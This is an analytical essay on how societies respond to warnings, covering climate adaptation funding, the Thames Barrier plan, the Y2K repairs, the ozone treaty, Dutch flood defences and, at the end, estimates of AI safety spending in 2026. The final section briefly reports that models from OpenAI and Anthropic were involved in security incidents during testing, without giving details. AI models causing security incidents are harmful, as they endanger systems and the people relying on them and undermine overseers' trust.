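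Most governments have accepted the warning, at least on paper. According to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025), 172 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy by August 2025, although 36 of them had let theirs go out of date. In countries' progress reports to the United Nations, most of the material on adaptation describes hazards, impacts and priorities. Only 15 percent of it covers actions and 7 percent covers results.

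### How UNEP measures the gap

The best-known measure of underfunding comes from the annual Adaptation Gap Report of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). For the 2025 edition, Watkiss and colleagues estimated developing countries' needs in two ways. They used models of individual sectors to estimate that climate change would impose an extra cost of $310 billion a year by 2035 under intermediate emissions. They also added up the needs listed in 97 countries' national plans and scaled the total up to all 155 developing countries, which gave $365 billion.

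Developed countries provided $26 billion of public money for adaptation in 2023, down from $28 billion the year before. That is $284 billion to $339 billion short of the two estimates of need. UNEP-CCC's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* (2025) describes this gap as 12 to 14 times current flows, but that is the ratio of total need to current flows. The gap is 11 to 13 times current flows.

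Even the corrected figure overstates the actual shortfall. The needs include projects that developing countries will pay for themselves, while the $26 billion leaves out their own governments' spending. It also leaves out private investment in the projects that governments have identified, currently about $5 billion a year, and money that developing countries provide to each other.

The needs in national plans, however, exclude purely private costs, such as a company's spending to protect its own factory (Watkiss and Butera, *The Adaptation Finance Gap, the New Collective Quantified Goal on Climate Finance*). Countries also have a reason to estimate their needs generously in plans that donors will read. Neither figure measures how much preparation would be proportionate to the threat.

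UNEP published its 2026 edition, *Ready? Not*, on 4 November, as allAfrica (2026) reported. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) and Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) give the main figures, which have changed little:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| National plans analysed | 97 | 115 |
| Needs by 2035, before inflation | $310–365 billion a year | About $305 billion a year |
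| Needs by 2035, after inflation | $440–520 billion a year | $420 billion a year |
| Public money from developed countries | $26 billion in 2023 | $28.2–31.7 billion in 2024 |

Funding grew by only about $1 billion between 2023 and 2024, so the new edition must also have raised the 2023 figure slightly. The estimate of needs is less stable than it appears in the table. According to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA advierte que la inversión privada en adaptación climática solo cubre* (2026), the estimate based on national plans fell by more than a fifth in a year, to $286 billion. The actual cost of adapting did not fall that much in a year, so the drop must come from changes in data and methods. EcoPortal also reports that the new edition takes account of domestic and private spending. It puts the private costs missing from national plans, such as protecting companies' buildings and keeping workers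 cool, at about $260 billion a year, which would nearly double the total.

In 2021, rich countries agreed to double their 2019 level of adaptation finance to about $40 billion by 2025. To reach that goal, finance would have to rise at least 26 percent from 2024 to 2025, while annual growth from 2019 to 2023 averaged 7 percent. According to UNEP's 2026 edition, they could still have met the goal because development banks probably increased their funding sharply in 2025. But the 2025 edition projected that total foreign aid would fall by 9 to 17 percent that year, after a 9 percent fall in 2024.

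### Why the same wall costs more in a poor country

Poor countries need to spend a much larger share of their income on adaptation. EcoPortal puts the median need at 3.7 percent of GDP in low-income countries, compared with 0.3 percent in the richest developing countries.

Poor countries also pay more to borrow. Suppose a sea wall costs $100 million, lasts thirty years and prevents $8 million of damage a year. A government that borrows at 3 percent interest repays $5.1 million a year, so the wall saves it money. At 10 percent it repays $10.6 million a year, which is more than the damage prevented, so its finance minister could be right to refuse the project even while fully understanding the danger.

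A grant or a cheap loan would change that decision, but much of the international money comes on less favorable terms. Loans and other debt made up 58 percent of international adaptation finance in 2022 and 2023, according to Carbon Brief. In 2023, loans at or near market rates exceeded cheaper loans for the first time. UNEP warns of an "adaptation investment trap", in which disasters push a country into debt, leaving it less money to prepare for the next one.

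Watkiss and Butera distinguish financing a project from funding it. A lender who provides $100 million for a wall finances it, but the taxpayers who repay the loan fund it. Counting loans and grants together hides this difference and makes rich countries look more generous than they are.

Private investors are unlikely to fill the funding gap, because a sea wall protects everyone behind it and has no customers to charge. UNEP's Adaptation Gap Report 2025 estimates that private investors could realistically put $50 billion a year into national adaptation priorities, ten times the current level but only 15 to 20 percent of what is needed. Households and governments in developing countries would often end up paying for even this investment.

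### What donors get for their money

A rich country gains little from a sea wall abroad. If it spends $1 billion on walls that prevent $3 billion of damage, and 2 percent of that benefit reaches it through trade and political stability, it gets back $60 million. By contrast, emission cuts slow warming for the donor wherever they happen.

The division of climate money is consistent with donors acting in their own interest. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for a balance between cutting emissions and adapting, but adaptation received only 26 percent of international climate finance from 2011 to 2020. Self-interest may not be the whole reason, since a flood wall, unlike a solar farm, doesn't produce electricity that can be sold to repay a loan. Donors also direct a higher proportion of public adaptation money to the countries most exposed to climate hazards, so they aren't guided only by self-interest.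 Even so, the least developed countries received $9 per person in 2022 and 2023, less than in previous years.

Donors can also free-ride on each other. A donor that halves its contribution keeps all the money it cuts, while the total barely changes. International goals do little to prevent this. At the 2024 UN climate conference, governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 for emission cuts and adaptation together, with developed countries taking the lead, but did not specify how much each country would contribute or how much would go to adaptation.

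The 2025 conference in Brazil called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. That would bring $85 billion to $120 billion a year, which would cover 20 to 29 percent of needs after inflation, Global Issues reports.

The next conference, COP31 in the Turkish city of Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without deciding on the proposed target of $120 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The hosts had drafted a general agreement, the Antalya pact, which lacked clear commitments on either fossil fuels or climate finance. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write for an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries, many of which were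 ready to accept the pact despite its weak text on adaptation money.

Delegates agreed on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They placed the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, entirely under the Paris Agreement and approved more work on indicators of progress. Governments found it easier to agree on how to manage and measure adaptation than on who should pay for it.

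### Waiting for the damage, or for relief

Adaptation costs money immediately, but its benefits start small and grow as the climate changes, so delay can be sensible. Suppose a wall costs 100 and the money could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, so building it means giving up 4 a year. If the wall would prevent 3 of damage this year and 5 percent more each year after that, the best time to finish it is about six years from now, when it would prevent 4 a year.

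But if the wall takes ten years to build, work should have started four years ago. A government that waits until the damage is large enough to justify the wall will go unprotected for a decade. To finish on time, officials have to commit the money while opponents can still point out that the wall would not pay for itself this year.

Expecting relief can weaken a town's motive to protect itself even when protection is worth the cost, a problem economists call *charity hazard*. Suppose a wall costs a town 60 and would prevent an expected loss of 100. If the town expects outside aid to cover half the loss, the wall would save it only 50, so it won't build. It would still build if it expected aid to cover less than 40 percent.

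The donor could do better by paying for prevention, because it expects to spend 50 on relief without the wall. If the donor and the town each pay 30 towards the wall, both are 20 better off. American grants such as BRIC can work this way. Insurance creates the same problem if the premium ignores the wall, because the town pays for the wall and the insurer keeps the savings. If the premium falls in line with the risk, the town has a reason to build.

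The evidence suggests that charity hazard, the tendency to prepare less when expecting aid, is real but limited. In 2018 Carolyn Kousky and colleagues found that federal disaster grants led American households to buy smaller amounts of flood insurance but did not change how many bought a policy. The study was about household insurance, so a town deciding whether to build a flood wall may behave differently.

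Charity hazard explains even less in poor countries, because they can't expect much relief. Nepal's $20 million claim for "loss and damage" money, which is meant for countries struck by climate disasters, would cover only 0.7 percent of the cost of the floods, according to Carbon Brief. A government wouldn't leave a flood wall unbuilt in the hope of getting back so little. High borrowing costs and scarce grants explain the shortfall there much better.

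### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

A rich country can raise the money for a sea wall but still has to decide how high to build it. In 1953 a North Sea storm flooded the east coast of England and killed 307 people. The same storm led the Netherlands to build its Delta Works. Britain's Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood.

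The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan in 2012 to protect London and the rest of the Thames estuary until 2100. The agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by then but considered a worst case of 2.7 metres. It risked leaving London exposed if it built only for 90 centimetres, and wasting billions of pounds if it built for 2.7 metres immediately.

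The agency avoided choosing between them. It listed possible measures, from raising the existing walls to building a new barrier further downstream, and worked out how much sea-level rise each could handle. It then tied the timing of each decision to changes in the estuary. Its staff track ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. They review the results every five years and the whole plan every ten.

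Suppose, to simplify, that the present defences can handle another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and a new barrier takes thirty years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 4 millimetres a year, it will rise 12 centimetres during those thirty years, so the agency should decide when the rise reaches 48 centimetres, 120 years from now. If the sea rises by 12 millimetres a year, it will rise 36 centimetres in that time, so the agency should decide at 24 centimetres, only 20 years from now.

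Measurements will gradually show which of these dates is right, so nobody has to know today. Under the plan, local authorities are also asked to reserve land for the larger measures, which keeps them possible and costs far less than building early. Waiting is safe only because the agency counts back from the date when the defences would fail and allows for the full build time. If the sea began to rise faster after the decision, thirty years might be too long, so the agency also needs a margin of safety.

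In 2023, as a result of the plan's first ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The barrier has to close more often as the sea rises, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes a failure more likely. It closed a record 50 times in the winter of 2013 to 2014. With higher walls upstream, operators can leave the gates open for smaller surges. The agency also set a 2040 deadline for choosing the long-term replacement, which has to be ready by 2070.

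Neither deadline comes with funding. The agency can use sea level rise to decide when to ask for a new barrier, but the government of the day will still have to pay for it. The walls are also a problem, because water comes in at the lowest section, however high the others are. Riverside landowners are responsible for many of these sections, and an owner who saves money on repairs can leave the neighbours exposed to flooding. In London the Environment Agency has legal powers to make such an owner do the repairs.

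## Warnings that were acted on

Britain finished the Thames Barrier 29 years after the flood that prompted it, and the barrier works. People also repaired the world's computers before 2000, phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone and closed off the Dutch estuaries. A theory of why societies neglect warnings must account for these cases too, since they show that voters' indifference to prevention and experts' fear of false alarms do not always block preparation.

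### The year 2000 fault

When computer storage was expensive, programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. In 1999 a program could subtract 65 from 99 and calculate that someone born in 1965 was 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Software with this fault might reject valid bank cards, miscalculate interest or stop working, possibly in thousands of organisations on the same day.

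Anderson (1999) recalls in *The Millennium Bug* that Cambridge had told its computer science students about the bug since the mid-1970s. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was about to install an accounting system with two-digit dates. His boss warned senior managers that they would have to start replacing the system within four years of installing it. They answered that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The boss resigned in February 1987, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

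In May 1995 a survey of 535 British organisations found that 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the Y2K problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organisations had done a full audit. According to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), directors began to pay attention because they needed auditors to approve their accounts. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get critical systems certified so that the auditors could give that approval.

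American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Y2K fault, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide totals are much less certain. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), backed by the United Nations and the World Bank, estimated that private organisations spent $200 billion. The often-quoted total of $500 billion came from a *Newsweek* journalist.

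Some of the repairs mattered. Thomas reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired without them, and that a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down in 1998 when its operators set the computers' clocks forward to 2000 as a test. About 10 percent of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Other faults remained. A program used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate patients' ages in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

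### Whether countries that spent little fared as well

The economist Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, and many small firms around the world did almost nothing, yet neither Italy nor these firms suffered serious failures. He thinks organisations should have repaired their most critical systems and fixed everything else only if it broke.

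Italy is weaker evidence than it seems, because it still spent a substantial amount. Thomas quotes Cooperation Center figures that put spending in 1999 at about $97 per telephone line in Italy, half the $195 spent in the United States. Telephone lines serve here as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that large Italian and Spanish companies treated the fault as a global problem, whatever their governments did.

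Late starters also got more for their money. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of program code, but better software tools cut that to a few cents. Italy could wait cheaply only because countries that started early had paid to develop those tools. Quiggin objects that the tools could hardly have helped if engineers had to check vast numbers of devices individually, and he asks why Australia didn't wait too. Australia probably could have waited with much of its ordinary equipment, but if every country had done so, the cheap tools might not have arrived in time.

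The evidence from small organisations supports Quiggin better, because Anderson studied some of them before the date arrived, when hindsight could not influence him. Cambridge University consists of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which run hotels, laboratories and medical equipment. Its staff checked their systems and repaired or replaced some. On 11 December 1999, Anderson wrote that none of the faults they had found would have seriously disrupted the university if ignored until January 2000. But a university can survive a month of disruption more easily than a bank or a power grid can.

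Fears about *embedded chips*, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines, turned out to be greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. A year later, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent. By then organisations had done much of the checking.

The Senate committee judged all the spending necessary. That is easy to believe of the money spent on banks, missiles and reactors, but not of the whole $100 billion. In July 1998 Anderson had put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5 percent. If the chance was the same in the United States, and repairs removed it entirely, they would have covered their cost if the disruption would have done $2 trillion of damage, about a fifth of a year's national output. This understates the case for the repairs, because Anderson made his guess when much of the work was already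 under way, and because smaller disruptions would have added to the damage. Still, a more selective programme would probably have given most of the protection for much less money.

Quiggin argues convincingly that managers did too much because they risked blame and a lawsuit if they skipped repairs and something failed, but almost nothing if they repaired too much. Some people took advantage of this. Thomas says suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it, and one Cambridge department asked for a new microwave oven. The threat of liability got people to act after the neglect of the 1980s, but it gave them no reason to limit repairs to a proportionate amount.

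Both main witnesses have a stake in the argument. Thomas led international work on the fault for the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had publicly predicted in 1999 that the fault would do little harm.

### Ozone: from hypothesis to treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

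Progress then stalled, although a substitute existed. DuPont, a chemical company with about a quarter of the CFC market, identified a replacement for its main product in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. The replacement cost more, so few customers would buy it while CFCs remained legal. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, reports that the company suspended its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, because it expected no political pressure to replace CFCs.

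In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The discovery of this "ozone hole" added urgency to efforts to limit CFCs, but it cannot fully explain the Montreal Protocol, the treaty often credited to it. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, which set up the framework for negotiations, in March 1985, two months before the scientists published, although AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the convention among the results of the hole. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, on 16 September 1987, researchers had still not announced the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to these chemicals.

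*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives more weight to DuPont's financial interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the company faced the threat of new American rules that its foreign competitors would escape. An international limit would put everyone under the same rules and create a market for more profitable substitutes. Even so, DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis" requiring the United States to act alone. Its announcement that it would stop making CFCs came only in March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026).

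Sunstein (2019) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States also had a strong national interest in the Montreal Protocol. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so free riding by other countries was no reason to hold back. American leaders judged the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases differently. George W. Bush said it "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy", and the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind.

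The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence and the substitutes improved, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. A special fund helped poorer countries. Every country has now joined, and the world has phased out about 98 percent of the listed chemicals relative to 1990 levels.

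Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, shows how much substitutes mattered. The Montreal Protocol covers it too, but many farmers had no equally good replacement, and American growers won exemptions for years after the 2005 phase-out deadline.

### Dutch flood defence

In the Netherlands the first warnings did not lead to adequate protection in time. A government study in 1937 found that the sea defences in the south-west could not withstand a severe storm. The engineer Johan van Veen and his colleagues proposed damming the estuaries, which would shorten the coastline that needed protection. The size of the project and then the Second World War delayed it, and workers did not close the first river mouth until 1950. On the night of 31 January 1953 the sea broke through the dikes and 1,836 people died.

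The Dutch government appointed a commission within three weeks of the 1953 flood. It could act quickly because engineers had already drawn up plans. In 1958 parliament passed a law authorizing the Delta Works, a system of dams, barriers and higher dikes. The largest barrier, across the Eastern Scheldt, opened in 1986 and cost about €2.5 billion. The last one, near Rotterdam, opened in 1997, 44 years after the flood.

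The commission also asked how high the dikes should be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig answered with what was in effect a formula for proportionate preparation. In a simplified example, the sea overtops a dike once in 100 years on average, a flood does €20 billion of damage, and each extra metre of dike costs €100 million and makes floods ten times rarer. The expected loss is €200 million a year, so all future losses, discounted at 4 percent, are worth €5 billion today.

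The first extra metre cuts that by €4.5 billion, to €500 million. The second cuts it by another €450 million, to €50 million. A third would save only €45 million, less than half its cost, so the government should add only two metres. Floods would then come once in 10,000 years. The commission chose the same standard for the densely populated coast of Holland, though its calculation was more complicated.

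Dikes need constant maintenance, and memories of the 1953 flood were bound to fade. In 1995 high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes, and the next year the Dutch parliament wrote safety standards for the main flood defences into law and required regular inspections. Standards in force since 2017 are intended to limit the yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind these defences by 2050.

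Dutch law also provides the money, through a separate Delta Fund created under a law that took effect in 2012. The fund sets aside more than €1 billion a year on average for flood protection and fresh water. Regional water boards, which levy their own taxes, share the cost of strengthening dikes. An inspector who finds a weak dike can therefore cite both the legal standard it fails and the budget for repairing it. Neither the 2005 asteroid law nor the 2018 law behind the BRIC grants guaranteed any money.

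### What the three cases share

| Feature | Year 2000 fault | Ozone | Dutch floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Yes | No | No |
| Known remedy | Yes, though slow and costly at first | Partly: substitutes existed but were not ready for every use | Yes |
| Identifiable payer | Owners of the computers | CFC producers and their customers | The state and the water boards |
| Liability | Strong, through lawsuits and audits | Weak, but producers feared new rules | Weak, but legal standards applied from 1996 |
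| Visible damage beforehand | Minor failures | Ozone loss from 1985 | The 1953 flood |
| Protected funding | No | Only for poorer countries | Yes, from 2012 |

In all three cases, people at least partly understood the remedy, and someone was clearly responsible for paying for it. None of the other features was present in all three. Only the computer fault had a fixed date, and in the other two cases much of the urgency came from visible damage.

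Protected funding mattered most for the Dutch, because flood defences need upkeep every year, whereas programmers could repair a system once and chemical companies could switch products once. Pandemic preparation also needs yearly upkeep, which may be why it fares so badly without a protected budget. The successful survey of kilometre-sized asteroids also had a known remedy and an obvious payer, and it cost so little that nobody had much reason to stop it.

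In each of the three successes, somebody with the power to act also stood to lose by delaying. Company directors needed clean accounts, DuPont feared American rules that would not bind its competitors, and Dutch officials had legal standards to meet. A known remedy and an obvious payer are not enough on their own. American officials knew how to replace the respirators they had used in 2009 and which agency should buy them, but they did not replace most of them and faced no penalty for it.

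This explanation fits the facts, but three successes cannot confirm it, because one can always find some combination of the six features that fits them. The features also overlap, since a fixed date makes it easier to assign blame and a known remedy makes it harder to excuse inaction.

Phillimore and Davison, in *A precautionary tale*, point out that companies and governments that usually oppose precautionary environmental policies championed the Y2K computer repairs. Self-interest is a likely reason. A company that repaired its payroll system kept most of the benefit, while a company that cut its greenhouse gas emissions would have shared the benefit with the whole world.

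All three successes also came late. Directors began to take the computer fault seriously about twenty years after Cambridge started teaching students about it. Governments signed the ozone treaty thirteen years after the first warning, and the Dutch built most of their defences after the disaster they were meant to prevent. These cases show that societies can act on a warning even after years of delay, and that engineers' early plans can still be useful when politicians do act.

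### Why successful preparation looks unnecessary

When preparation prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. The BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* quotes the columnist Daniel Finkelstein, who compared the people who took credit for a quiet New Year to a man selling tiger repellent in a London high street: "No-one who bought my tiger repellent has been hurt."

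When people prepare thoroughly for a threat and nothing happens, the quiet outcome is very little evidence of whether they or the sceptics were right about the danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a threat is real, and that if it is, preparation will prevent the harm 95 percent of the time. If everyone prepares and nothing happens, the official should lower the chance that the threat was real only to about 49 percent.

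Outcomes in places that did not prepare are much better evidence of whether a threat was real. If a real threat would leave an unprepared country unharmed only 20 percent of the time, seeing such a country unharmed should lower the chance that the threat was real from 50 percent to 17 percent. This is why people arguing about the computer fault keep returning to Italy, and why it matters so much whether Italy was really unprepared.

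Both supporters and sceptics of the Y2K work were dissatisfied afterwards. The Cooperation Center complained in February 2000 that national coordinators were already facing "second guessing" from people who had not done the work. Quiggin wrote in a later essay, *Y2K*, that sceptics like him had received "vindication, but no credit". A careful evaluation might have helped settle the dispute, but governments had little interest in one. Australia's official account of its programme, which cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

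The ozone treaty met the same objection. A little over ten years after governments signed it, Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu*, an advocacy paper against climate regulation, argued that the threat had been far less serious than scientists first said. There was better evidence to answer the objection this time, because scientists could make a kind of measurement that nobody can make for the computer failures that never happened. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone hole kept returning each spring after production fell, and scientists could measure how ozone loss changed with the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. From this they could estimate how much worse the damage would have become without the treaty.

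### Counting the warnings that nobody remembers

Inquiries usually start with a disaster and look back for warnings, which can make neglect seem far more common than it is. Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings, each with a 5 percent chance of coming true. Governments prepare properly for half of them, and this prevents the disaster nine times out of ten. About 25 disasters will strike where governments did not prepare, and two or three where they did. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find that governments neglected the warning in about 91 percent of cases, although they heeded half of all warnings. Few people will ever study the roughly 950 warnings that would have come to nothing anyway.

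Systematic collections of such cases are scarce. *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by AI Impacts, examined whether anyone had successfully tackled a severe and complicated problem decades ahead, with little scientific support and little chance to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, thought that work on AI risk might have to succeed under those conditions. It reviewed 20 possible cases, spending about half an hour on each, and scored them out of 10.

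The comparison case was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret from Nazi Germany. His case scored 7.24, and none of the 20 cases scored higher. Early warnings about antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11. The year 2000 computer bug scored 5.76, and the researchers set it aside because programmers could fix it easily without starting long in advance. Six cases seemed worth further study. In most cases people had more chance to learn as they went along than the researchers had expected. Swiss military planners, for example, could watch other countries' wars to see which defences worked.

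The researchers searched for a much narrower kind of action than preparation in general, so their survey does not show that preparation is rare. Repairing dikes after a well-understood warning, for example, could be proportionate without counting as prescient. The cases came from internet searches, acquaintances and people responding to a bounty, so they are not a representative sample. The scores are also so uncertain that more than half of the cases could have scored above Szilárd on the researchers' most generous estimates.

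The survey included some warnings that proved wrong, which most histories leave out. One was *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book predicting mass famine. Another was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Researchers need cases like these to judge whether societies respond too much as well as too little.

AI Impacts' later list of warning signs also has a selection problem. It describes 12 events or kinds of event in six industries, from the Chernobyl nuclear accident to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and by a simple count 10 of them led to some change in policy or regulation. But the list covers events that activists used to press for new policies, so it includes many cases where they succeeded. A new event would therefore not necessarily have an 83 percent chance of changing policy.

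A fair test would begin with warnings recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could, for example, take every threat in a set of national risk registers and scientific academies' reports from the 1990s. For each threat, they would record experts' estimates at the time of its probability, the likely damage, and the cost of the available measures. Other researchers would then judge the preparations made over the following twenty years, without being told whether the harm occurred. They would have to record overspending as well as neglect.

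A sample of 100 warnings would be enough for a rough answer. If governments had prepared proportionately for 20 of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 12 and 28 percent. Even this sample would miss some successes, because officials who fix a problem as soon as an engineer reports it may never put it in a risk register, and there is no warning to count when a programmer used four-digit years from the start.

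Until someone does this work, nobody can say what share of warnings leads to proportionate preparation. Hindsight affects some of the evidence of neglect more than the rest. Investigators examined Britain's response to Exercise Cygnus because COVID-19 followed. But NASA's asteroid search was short of money for years without a disaster drawing attention to it, and the case for building vaccine factories in advance rests on expected losses from future pandemics. Those examples are still not a random sample, since researchers and campaigners chose them partly because the shortfall looked large.

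## How much is spent on AI safety and how much would be justified

Nobody knows yet whether the warnings about artificial intelligence will come true, so hindsight cannot distort the record of how people respond to them. Researchers and company heads warn that someone could use advanced AI to design a deadly virus, or that people could lose control of a system more capable than themselves. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

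*AI safety spending* is money spent to prevent severe harm from AI systems. Estimates vary because some include defences against engineered viruses and hackers, and because much of the work that makes a chatbot safer also makes it more useful.

### What the earlier cases predict

NASA's asteroid search got more money when it served human spaceflight, and the vaccine factory in Holly Springs survived because it could sell seasonal vaccine. This pattern suggests that AI developers will pay first for safety work that improves their products, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Work that benefits everyone, including rival developers, will probably depend mostly on donors, because each government tends to leave others to pay for it.

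Spending on evaluation, or testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves, should grow before spending on remedies. Evaluation is fairly cheap, produces results within months and commits nobody to an expensive decision. Public funding should also rise after incidents, as it does after disease outbreaks.

These are not true forecasts, because much of the spending has already happened and anyone who knows the figures can pick mechanisms that fit them. But they can still be wrong, and some partly are.

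### Spending in 2026

The best figures come from the funders. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes its work in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the plans of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), published a budget plan for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an increase. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) gives figures for the American testing centre, CAISI. The table's figure for companies' own spending is a guess from *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page.

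| Spender | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Grants promised for technical safety, security and bringing people into the field, some of them for several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million, being finalised in 2026 | Grants on biological threats, cyberattacks, model safety and young people |
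| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year; £120 million extra announced in October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $11 million; $28 million requested for 2027 | Testing American and Chinese models, and promoting American AI |
| AI companies | $400–700 million in 2025 (a guess) | Testing, research on how models work, and training that also improves products |

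Other foundations probably add several hundred million dollars, though some of that passes between funders and gets counted twice. If company spending grew in 2026 at the wiki's rate of 40 to 50 percent, the total for the year is probably between $2 billion and $3 billion, but it could well lie outside that range. The wiki's figure for all philanthropic spending in 2025, $150 million to $250 million, is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year, and its guess for companies could be just as far off.

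Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, largely for AI. Spending on AI safety is less than 1% of that, though the ratio alone doesn't establish whether it is too low.

### How the predictions fare

Donors pay for most of the work outside companies. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are more than ten times the regular yearly budgets of the British and American institutes combined. Free riding can explain low government spending, but not spending on this scale by one donor. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, so a large part of the field depends on their decisions.

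Voters put little pressure on governments to take over this spending. The Counterfactual, a blog that argues for more political work on AI, cites a poll from spring 2026 in which AI came near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24 percent, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living. Large majorities favour AI safety rules when pollsters ask, but, as with flood prevention, few people vote on the issue.

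Governments have put evaluation first, as predicted, but donors have not. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on *alignment*, or making AI systems do what people intend. Private donors may be able to fund slower work because they don't have to show results before the next budget. The OpenAI Foundation plans to support both evaluation and alignment research, since OpenAI lists independent testing, industry standards and foundational research among its aims.

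There is little evidence that companies favour work that serves their products. The wiki's guess includes training with human feedback, which teaches a chatbot to be helpful as well as harmless, but it does not show how much of the money goes to that training. Companies' gifts to outsiders, however, often consist of their own products. Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million of computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the backers of Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Such gifts probably cost the companies less than their stated value and may create future customers.

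British funding rose after AI security incidents. In October 2025 DSIT planned to hold the AI Security Institute's budget at £60 million a year until 2030, enough to maintain its current work. A year later the Treasury added £120 million. If the institute spreads the money over the three years to 2029/30, its budget will be two thirds higher than planned. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that concern had grown by then, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Coefficient Giving, however, had already doubled its commitments in 2025. It attributes its growth to faster progress in AI and the prospect of new donors.

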